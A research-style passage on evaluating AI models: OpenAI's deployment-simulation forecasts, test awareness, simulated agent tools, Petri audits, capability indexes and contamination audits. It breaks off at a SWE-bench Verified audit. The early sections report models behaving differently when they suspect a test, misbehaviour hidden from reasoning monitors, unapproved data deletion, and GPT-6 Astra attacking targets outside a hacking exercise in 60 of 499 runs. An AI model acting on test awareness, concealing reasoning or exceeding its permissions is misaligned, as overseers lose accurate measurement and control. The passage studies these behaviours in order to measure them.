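The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for the same behavior. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 21. A forecast that assumed no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of only 3.2.

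To find out where such errors come from, the team ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prompts from its own real conversations. This splits the error into two parts:

forecast / real rate = (simulation on old prompts / simulation on new prompts) × (simulation on new prompts / real rate)

The first part shows the effect of changes in what people ask. The second should be 1 if the test environment works exactly like ChatGPT, because the model and the source of the prompts are the same. The two parts can offset each other, so a forecast may be accurate despite two errors.

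For the largest errors, the environment mattered more. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator case (21/2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real service, and they have since fixed it. That is encouraging because a company can control its software, unlike what users will ask next month.

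But users' requests shift over time. In the median category, the misbehavior rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during those weeks. The team sampled prompts from a long period and now thinks the most recent prompts would have been better.

### Do models recognize a simulation as a test?

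A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave better during the test than afterward. A low rate of misbehavior on the test would then have little construct or predictive validity. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's ability to recognize tests in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

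| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated deployment | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary tests ranged from math competition problems to scenarios meant to elicit cheating. Their format usually showed that they were tests, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. When the separate copy misclassified real traffic as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

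A commenter on the forum version thinks the model also becomes suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly. The commenter believes the simulated rates are slightly lower than the real ones because these events happen less often in a simulation.

The gap between 5% and 99% is strong evidence that real prompts look more natural. But GPT-5.2 was answering prompts from its own earlier conversations. In an actual forecast, another model wrote the earlier replies, and the new model might notice that. Searching the written reasoning also misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

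### Simulating agents and their tools

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on what their tools return. OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems, where it could do the damage that OpenAI wants to forecast, so another model simulates the tools' responses.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge saw the original ending and the simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a perfect simulation, the judge would pick the simulated ending half the time. The judge picked it in 11.6% of cases when the tool simulator had no extra help, and in 49.5% when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

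The claim that simulations look like real use to the model clearly holds less well for GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks, which were tested later, than for GPT-5.2's chats. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, the judge picked the simulated ending in 42.6% of cases. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last figure is not a clean comparison because the original traffic came from a mix of models.

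This matters because OpenAI used the simulation to argue that Astra is better aligned. On 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times for severe misbehavior, such as deleting data without approval, and Sol 73 times. The difference is too large to be chance. Astra also had about 57% fewer severe flags when OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This check addresses only part of the objection, because it can't exclude tasks where a model suspected a test but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

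### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat this work because OpenAI's conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, the public collection behind WildBench. They had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of its conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those from real ChatGPT use. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat rates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

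This is a respectable result for conversations that were two to three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. WildChat conversations elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although no model in 2023 showed this behavior. But the errors ranged widely. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the forecasts were within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, or a factor of 11. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 could therefore mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110.

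The errors were worst in six categories connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools or promising to keep working in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors there were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. They also give an average error of only 3.6 for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures can't come from the same kind of average, so a few enormous errors probably account for the 37. The errors were large in these six categories because hardly any of the sampled conversations involved tools, about two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

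Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and a judge may need it to tell a lie from a mistake. Without the reasoning, the average error rose from 3.6 to 4.0 for misalignment and roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the judge must decide whether the model knew it was unsure.

### Petri and a correlation of 0.973

Petri is a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented conversations instead of real ones. A researcher describes a situation, and an auditor model plays the user and simulates any tools over many turns, adapting to what the tested model does. A judge model then grades the conversation. Researchers use Petri to provoke rare and serious misbehavior, such as deceiving people, resisting oversight or trying to avoid being shut down.

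Sheahan and Carroll found that models rank almost identically on WildChat and Petri, even though WildChat seems almost the opposite of Petri, since most of its users just wanted something written. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a published chart of Petri scores. For those eleven, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order. Moving one model by two places could account for the difference.

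Sheahan and Carroll give two possible readings:

- Ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency to behave well or badly, which also shows up when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap test on everyday prompts would tell us something about dangerous behavior.
- Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures, such as making things up or agreeing to requests that the model should refuse. If so, the agreement shows only that both tests measure general quality, and Petri's total may not isolate the serious risks it was built to find.

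They don't know which reading is right. The second needs fewer assumptions, because common failures can easily dominate an average. Comparing only Petri's scores for deception or resistance to oversight would help decide between them.

Both sets of scores improved over time, which could by itself explain why they agree, even if the two tests have little else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time would remove this effect, but 11 models are too few for that.

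Another concern is that the judge came from OpenAI and might favor the company's own models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The judge's preferences can't easily explain the match with Petri, however, because Petri's scores came from elsewhere. To build the comparison, Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer from release dates which models some unlabeled points on the chart represented.

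### Forecasts after GPT-5.4

OpenAI has kept using the method, but its forecasts have proved hard to check. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the simulation "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. It showed GPT-5.4's real and simulated rates next to the forecasts for GPT-5.5. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi thought the two models looked about even on dishonesty if GPT-5.4's simulated rates were used. This comparison is fairer because a bias in the simulation affects both models, and OpenAI adopted it for its next forecasts.

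By July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it had changed the simulation so much that it could no longer fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. That comparison is the fifth step of the method and distinguishes it from an ordinary test. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks in future.

In April the company forecast that 56 per 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy. In July it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when it simulated both models with the new system, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in the measurement rather than in the models.

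The July report did check the simulation itself. When GPT-5.5 answered prompts from its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. The report also forecast a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in bad replies about mental health. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 for each category without correcting for the number of categories, so one in ten categories could appear significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

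For coding agents, one forecast has some support from real use. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model.

### Rare failures and other blind spots

A random sample of ordinary conversations contains few rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, the sample has to be about three times as large as the average gap between failures, so a failure that occurs once in ten million replies requires a sample of about 30 million. A service that handled a billion messages a day would still produce such a failure about 100 times daily.

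Like MultiChallenge and HealthBench, the simulation stops after one reply. It also can't show how people will change their requests once they learn what a new model can do. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were also about single replies.

Using the same judge before and after the release makes the two rates comparable but hides the judge's mistakes. If the judge overlooks a certain kind of lie, it will do so both times, and the forecast will look accurate. OpenAI is strictly forecasting how many replies its judge will flag. For several kinds of dishonesty, the judge also relies on the model's written reasoning, so a model that reasons less openly would appear more honest in both measurements.

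The company that makes the model also holds the conversations, runs the judge and reports the results, so no outsider can recount the flagged replies. Public registration does make it harder to adjust a forecast quietly, and it lets anyone see how the GPT-5.4 forecasts changed.

For rare and serious behavior, evaluators still have to build situations that provoke it. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute did this for GPT-6 Astra with a version of Petri. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, while other models simulated all the tools. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much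 this suspicion affected its actions.

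## The Artificial Analysis index and other ways to combine scores

Deployment Simulation gives a separate forecast for each kind of misbehavior, but people choosing a model often want a single number. HELM first combined its scores using the mean win rate and later used a plain average. Newer methods differ mainly in how they weight the tests and how they handle models that are missing some scores.

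### Nine tests and their weights

Artificial Analysis runs nine tests itself and combines the results into a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 27, 2026, gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each.

| Test | Weight | What the model has to do | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Tasks from business projects that run for several weeks, with thousands of source files | One of three model judges checks a rubric or compares two models' work |
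| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Office routines across simulated apps | A program checks the result |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer requests about long documents | A model judge; every criterion must pass |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change the code of real open-source projects | Software tests, and a rubric with a model judge |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Technical jobs on a command line | Software tests |
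| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research tasks on a command line | Software tests |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 research-level physics problems | A grading server |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer 3,000 factual questions or decline | A model judge with the correct answers |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 very hard academic questions | A model judge with the correct answers |

AA-Omniscience contributes two scores to the index, one for correct answers (10%) and one for avoiding wrong guesses (5%). A model that declined every question would get zero on the first and full marks on the second.

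A language model does at least some of the grading in tests that make up 60% of the index. GPT-5.6 Luna grades three of the tests, which make up 30% of the index, so any bias it has affects all three. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced three older graders with Luna and updated one of the datasets. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most models' scores changed by less than a point, although one rose by 2.7. These changes are small for most purposes, but only three points separate the top three models in version 5.

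### What changed from version 4.3

Version 5 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026) dropped the company's adaptation of GDPval, the scientific coding test SciCode, and a test of reasoning over long texts. It also halved the weight of GDP.pdf. These changes freed 30% of the index for FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science. The company replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of its questions, and revised AA-Omniscience and CritPt. Only 35% of the weight is on tests that stayed the same. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train on, now make up 60% of the index.

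The new selection of tests widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 in version 5. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counts as open-weight although its developer had not yet released the weights, scores 46. Two tests that are new to the index explain more than half of the gap. Kimi is 25 points behind Opus on Terminal-Bench-Science, which counts for 15% of the index, and 31 behind on HLE-Diamond, which counts for 10%, so together they account for about 7 of the 12 points. Kimi has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which was already in the index.

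Index scores can be compared over time only if they come from the same version of the index and the same model settings. For example, Opus scores 58 at maximum effort but 35 at low effort, which is one point below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort.

### How a change of weights reverses two models

A weighted average is the sum of each test's score times its weight, so one model's lead over another is

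lead = w₁ × (difference on test 1) + w₂ × (difference on test 2) + …

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 46 on FrontierCode and 59 on Terminal-Bench-Science. GPT-6 Astra scores 42 and 63. Suppose an index contained only these two tests.

| Weights (FrontierCode / Terminal-Bench-Science) | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 51.2 | 50.4 |
| 50% / 50% | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 40% / 60% | 53.8 | 54.6 |

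A software company could defend the first set of weights and a laboratory the last one.

The ranking on the full index is harder to reverse in this way. Opus leads Astra by 58 to 57, and moving one percentage point of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science reduces that lead by 0.08 points, so closing a one-point gap would require moving 12.5 of FrontierCode's 15 percentage points. But the gap is within sampling error. Tests with fewer than 150 tasks make up 70% of the index, and by Miller's formula the choice of tasks alone gives a score like Opus's a margin of error of up to about 3 points either way, even without counting AA-Briefcase.

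As in HELM Long Context, a test counts for more than its weight suggests when models' scores on it differ widely. CritPt still has a 10% weight in version 5 of the index, but the company removed 30 of the test's 70 problems. Seven leading models had solved those 30 in all five attempts. Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40 and Opus 61%. If both always solved the other 30, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, so removing those problems nearly doubled the gap.

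AA-Briefcase results are points on a scale like Arena's, so Artificial Analysis converts them to percentages by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 points becomes 5 percentage points on the test and, at the test's published weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled the test's influence on most comparisons without changing that weight.

Equal weights for the four categories are easy to understand, but they aren't an estimate of how people use models. Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for single fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights. The HealthBench results are probably the most relevant to the woman with the ibuprofen question, but the company, which runs that test, leaves it out of the Intelligence Index.

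### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A weighted average needs every model's score on every test. This makes it hard to compare models over several years, because the tests that separated models in 2023 are too easy now and nobody gave the 2026 tests to most of the old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles this by estimating each model's ability together with each test's difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks.

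The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with ability. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

Suppose test X has a difficulty of 140, test Y has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model A has taken only X and scores 73%. Model B has taken only Y and scores 50%. With this slope, a model scores 73% when its ability is 10 points above the test's difficulty, so A's ability is 150. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, so B's ability is 155 and it ranks above A despite its lower score. The formula predicts that B would get 82% on X and A would get 38% on Y.

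The comparison works only because other models have scores on both tests. If those models consistently score lower on Y than on X, the program estimates how much harder Y is. It estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once by fitting them to the whole table of scores.

A test's slope partly replaces the weight an index designer would otherwise choose for it. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from an expected score of 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A 10-percentage-point improvement on WeirdML therefore represents a larger gain in ability than the same improvement on ARC-AGI. The method also estimates how noisy each test is and relies less on the noisy ones. It doesn't choose which tests go in the table, so a table with many math tests would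 produce a measure of general ability that leans toward math.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune models for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overestimate those models. Developers also choose which results to publish, so Epoch runs its own tests and uses leaderboards that report results regardless of how they turn out. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score, because scores outside that range are weak evidence of its ability.

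### Can anyone measure how much better a model is?

The ECI scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 is slightly larger than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but it may not reflect a larger improvement in capability.

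*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes that kind of reading, arguing that benchmark scores may show that one model is better than another but not how much better. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test isn't 50% better at math than someone who gets 4. A formula such as Epoch AI's produces distances between models, but those distances depend on the formula's assumptions about how scores rise with ability. The 2025 paper behind Epoch's index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began with a simpler assumption, that accuracy rises roughly in a straight line until a test becomes too easy.

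The current version of the ECI replaced an earlier one to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty, according to Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. It also introduced a choice about how to treat perfect scores. Under the formula, no finite ability leads to a score of 100%, so the program changes perfect scores to 99.9%. On a test with a slope of 0.1, 99.9% corresponds to an ability 69 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 46 points. A model's other results reduce the effect on its estimated ability, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points out that the choice still affects the index.

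The distances between models' scores can change a lot while their ranking barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used benchmark scores to estimate how fast the price of AI falls for a given quality. Its main estimate was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998) but shifted the estimated price change by 0.49 log points a year. A stable ranking is enough for choosing a model, but claims about the speed of progress also require evidence that the distances are stable.

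### BenchPress and missing scores

If tests are so closely related that one scale can describe them, running them all may be unnecessary. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They found 2,604 of the 11,172 possible scores (23.3%), about half of which came from someone other than the model's developer. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the missing scores.

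BenchPress describes every model with two numbers and every benchmark with two numbers. It first converts scores with the logit function, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. In simplified form, the prediction is

logit(score) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

where the a values belong to the model and the b values to the benchmark. A model with the values 2 and 0.5 on a benchmark with the values 0.6 and 0.4 gets 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which converts back to a score of 80%. The program starts with rough values, holds the benchmarks' numbers fixed while it finds the best ones for the models, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the numbers settle.

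To measure the error, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid known scores and predicted them. The median error was 4.6 points, so half of the predictions were further off than that. Results were similar when BenchPress had only a few scores for each model:

| What BenchPress had to work with | Median error |
|---|---|
| Known scores with some hidden at random | 4.6 points |
| Five chosen benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam | 3.93 points |
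| Five cheaper benchmarks, including MATH-500 and Aider Polyglot | 4.55 points |
| Five scores for each of 27 newer models, with training data from before their release | 4.83 points |

The last row best indicates how it would do on a new model. The 3.93 probably slightly overstates its performance, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos picked those five benchmarks using the same table of scores.

Errors of this size are hard to avoid with public data. Repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5. BenchPress may therefore be nearly as accurate as such a table allows.

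The predictions also put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order on the same benchmark. That figure doesn't count mistakes about models whose true scores are within five points of each other, which are the pairs customers most often have trouble choosing between. A developer could reasonably use BenchPress to decide which of 40 tests are worth running on an early version of a model, but it would be a poor way to choose between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are 4 points apart on several tests.

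A benchmark with a predictable score can still be useful. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running it shows where a model fails and whether the model's training data may have included the questions. A score higher than predicted could be a sign of this contamination.

### Factor analysis and the effect of size

Psychologists have long tried to explain results on many tests with a few underlying abilities. Factor analysis treats each score as a weighted sum of hidden factors plus an error specific to that test. If two tests correlate at 0.9 and 0.8 with a single factor, they should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If both are math tests and they correlate at 0.85 instead, one factor is not enough to explain the scores, and the analysis may add a second that mainly affects math.

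Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarize earlier studies that looked for common factors in language models' scores. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models' results on 27 HELM tasks: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor, which accounted for 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Two factors best fit BenchPress's own data. The number of factors seems to depend on the models and tests in the sample, so none of them can safely be treated as a fixed part of how language models work.

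Another way to combine scores comes from computer scientists' work on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and the computing power used in training. Ruan and colleagues replaced size with ability in their "observational scaling laws". They condense scores on standard benchmarks into a few numbers per model using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that capture the most variation. They then fit a curve that predicts performance on a new task from those numbers. This works even when developers haven't published a model's size.

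Kearns argues that both approaches mostly measure model size. Psychologists' methods don't account for size because people have no equivalent of a model with ten times as many parameters. When a sample includes both small and large models, the large ones do better on nearly everything, and this appears in the analysis as one big general ability. Principal component analysis also mistakenly counts the errors of individual tests as part of the ability.

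| Method | Assumed structure |
|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Hidden abilities produce scores, with an error for each test |
| Observational scaling laws | Existing scores yield ability estimates, which predict new scores |
| Structured capabilities model | Size influences hidden abilities, which produce scores, with an error for each test |

Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the other two. If two language models have the same number of parameters but one does better on logic puzzles than its size would predict, the structured model can attribute the difference to an ability in logic and keep it separate from the common effect of size.

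Kearns fitted all three methods to open models' results on the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The results came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. The structured model had no dominant general factor and fitted better than factor analysis on measures that penalize complexity. It also predicted results on subtasks left out of the fitting more accurately than observational scaling laws did. These findings are encouraging, but the left-out subtasks came from the same collection, so predicting them is a fairly easy test of how well the abilities generalize. The method also requires each model's size, which the developers of most leading commercial models keep secret.

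### General ability or shared causes?

Correlations between test scores have two possible explanations. Models may have a general ability that they use on many tasks, as a single ECI score suggests. Or the scores may rise together because of model size, training and the way people build tests, even if the abilities tested have little in common.

Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of model size. That alone would make them correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the actual correlation is 0.75, then the correlation among models of the same size is

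(0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.31

Most of the apparent common ability would disappear if we compared models of equal size. Kearns's results suggest that something like this happened on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

General ability could still be real, with size as its cause. A larger model may be better at both law and arithmetic, and a customer would be right to prefer it for both. Removing the effect of size would then remove some of the differences the customer cares about. But the calculation does show that a dominant factor isn't proof that models have a single skill such as "reasoning".

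Scores on different benchmarks can also rise together because developers try to improve math, coding and factual knowledge all at once. The models they release will improve on all three, even if each gain needed its own training data. Experiments that change one thing at a time are therefore more informative here than correlations. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on conversations, for example, its MT-Bench score rose far more than its MMLU score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are also uneven. It ranks first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scores only 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68%. Neither result would be likely if one general ability determined all the scores.

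Similar test designs can also raise correlations. Two multiple-choice tests reward the same skill at ruling out options, two tests graded by the same model judge favor the same kinds of answers, and the same contamination can inflate scores on multiple public tests.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the first explanation, which is that models differ in overall level and that knowing a model's level allows a decent guess at most of its scores. The evidence doesn't establish that the level has one cause or that it will keep predicting scores when developers change how they train models. This uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use a math score as evidence about the quality of a model's medical advice, though it may not matter much to a customer choosing among models already on the market.

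Even if one benchmark perfectly predicted scores on another, that would not show that either predicts performance in real use. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the models' medical exam scores poorly predicted how well their users did. A second exam that produced the same scores would have predicted this just as poorly.

BenchPress could in principle add a column to its table for a measure of real use, such as the share of people who chose the right level of care after talking to each model, and test whether benchmark scores predict it. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only columns with results for at least eight models, and Bean and colleagues' trial covered three.

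## What audits of existing benchmarks have found

An index can be no better than the tests in it, and several teams have checked the tests themselves. Some read hundreds of papers to see how researchers built their benchmarks. Others searched training data for leaked questions or had engineers review the tasks one by one.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters*, published in November 2025, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522 by removing papers that were off topic, such as those about speed or energy use. Then 29 experts cut the set to 445 by hand and answered 21 questions about each remaining paper.

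| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it tests | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Picks at least some tasks at random | 17.1% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Uses only tasks that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Although 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, 47.8% of those definitions concerned abilities that experts define in different ways or not clearly at all, such as harmlessness. So only about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) had a widely accepted definition.

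The review recorded how researchers picked their tasks but not whether they justified the choice. Besides the 12.3% that relied entirely on convenient sources, another 27.0% relied on them in part. Such sources can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, a school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model that does well on them may still fail when the numbers are large.

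Some of these percentages depend on the reviewer. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 papers, and their average agreement after correcting for chance was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing on about 76% of papers. I expect the 16.0% to be more reliable than the 53.4%, because it is fairly easy to see whether a paper reports a margin of error, while the 53.4% requires a judgment about what counts as evidence.

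GPT-4o mini's screening had an F1 score of 84% on 50 papers, so it probably discarded some papers that belonged in the review. The review also lacks benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

The team makes eight recommendations and applies them to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school math problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the ability | Clear about the kind of math, but doesn't separate reading from reasoning |
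| Measure only that ability | Slips in arithmetic can cost points |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied and checked by people, but without reworded versions |
| Explain the limits of reused data | Not an issue, since the questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | Needs secret questions and a marker text that would reveal a leak |
| Use statistics to compare models | Reports several runs with standard deviations |
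| Analyze the errors | No analysis |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compares itself with other math sets, but not with logical reasoning in general |

Despite the gaps, the team considers GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math. It objects to treating the score as a measure of "logical reasoning". Nearly every paper in the review had a weakness, but a benchmark such as GSM8K can miss several recommendations and still support a modest claim.

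### Contamination that filters miss

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for long runs of text that match a test question. This misses examples that teach the same solution in other words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such examples in the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish what they trained it on. The search had three steps:

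1. A program converted test questions and about 260 gigabytes of training text into lists of numbers that represent meaning. The text included all the data from the later stages of training and 1% of the data from the first.
2. For each test question, the program picked out the closest training examples.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether learning to solve an example would be enough to solve the test question. Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the matches.

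Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one match, as did 75.9% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter, including those described for GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 itself, removed more than 6.5% of the matching pairs.

The MBPP figure is less serious than it sounds. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and Olmo's training data contained a different function that does the same thing. Most people who learn to program encounter this exercise. A match like this undermines the claim that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, but not that it can write common functions.

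Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such examples raise scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. They trained clean and contaminated versions of three small models, each on 10,000 examples. For the contaminated versions, 500 of the examples were variants of MuSR questions, four for each question in half of the test. After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the clean ones on the *other* half of the questions. Deleting the questions known to have leaked would therefore not fully correct a score.

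The size of the effect is less certain. About 6 of Olmo's 11 points came from a drop in the clean model's score between the fifth and tenth passes. The team also took the contamination rate from MBPP because it had found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions. MuSR-style puzzles made up 5% of the resulting data, which seems a lot for one benchmark.

It is also unclear whether the models had learned only how to do well on one test. Olmo didn't improve on a second set of mystery stories, but its score there was near chance anyway. When the team trained it on variants of MBPP exercises, its score on another programming test, HumanEval, rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like ordinary learning.

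### How contamination tests go wrong

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders commonly test whether a model has memorized a question by showing it the first part and seeing whether it can write the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tried this on seven models with problems from the 2026 AIME, which the models could not have memorized because they were all released before the exam took place. When the models saw the first 80% of a problem, they still completed it word for word in 6.2% of cases. AIME problems often end with a phrase like "Find m+n", which anyone who knows the competition could guess. There were no such false alarms when the models saw only 40% or 60% of a problem.

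The test can also miss contamination. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 when given the first 60% of each. Anand found that a model DeepSeek made by training this one further could complete only 2.6%. It may have lost the exact wording but kept the benefit of having seen the problems. A low completion rate is therefore weak evidence that a model never saw the problems.

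Estimates of contamination can vary widely with the detection method. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, applied two methods to the same 513 MMLU questions. Searching the web for the questions and their answers flagged 13.8% as contaminated. Asking models to fill in a missing word or answer option flagged 72.5% on average. Neither figure is a good estimate of what the models had memorized, because a question on the web may not be in the training data, and a missing word is often easy to guess. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, concludes that no single method covers every type of contamination and recommends that audits analyze false positives.

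### SWE-bench Verified

Few benchmarks have been checked as much as SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Each task is a problem that programmers had already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the problem report and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check that the change solves the problem and breaks nothing else.

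The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had some vague tasks and some tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software problems.

Eighteen months later it stopped using the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

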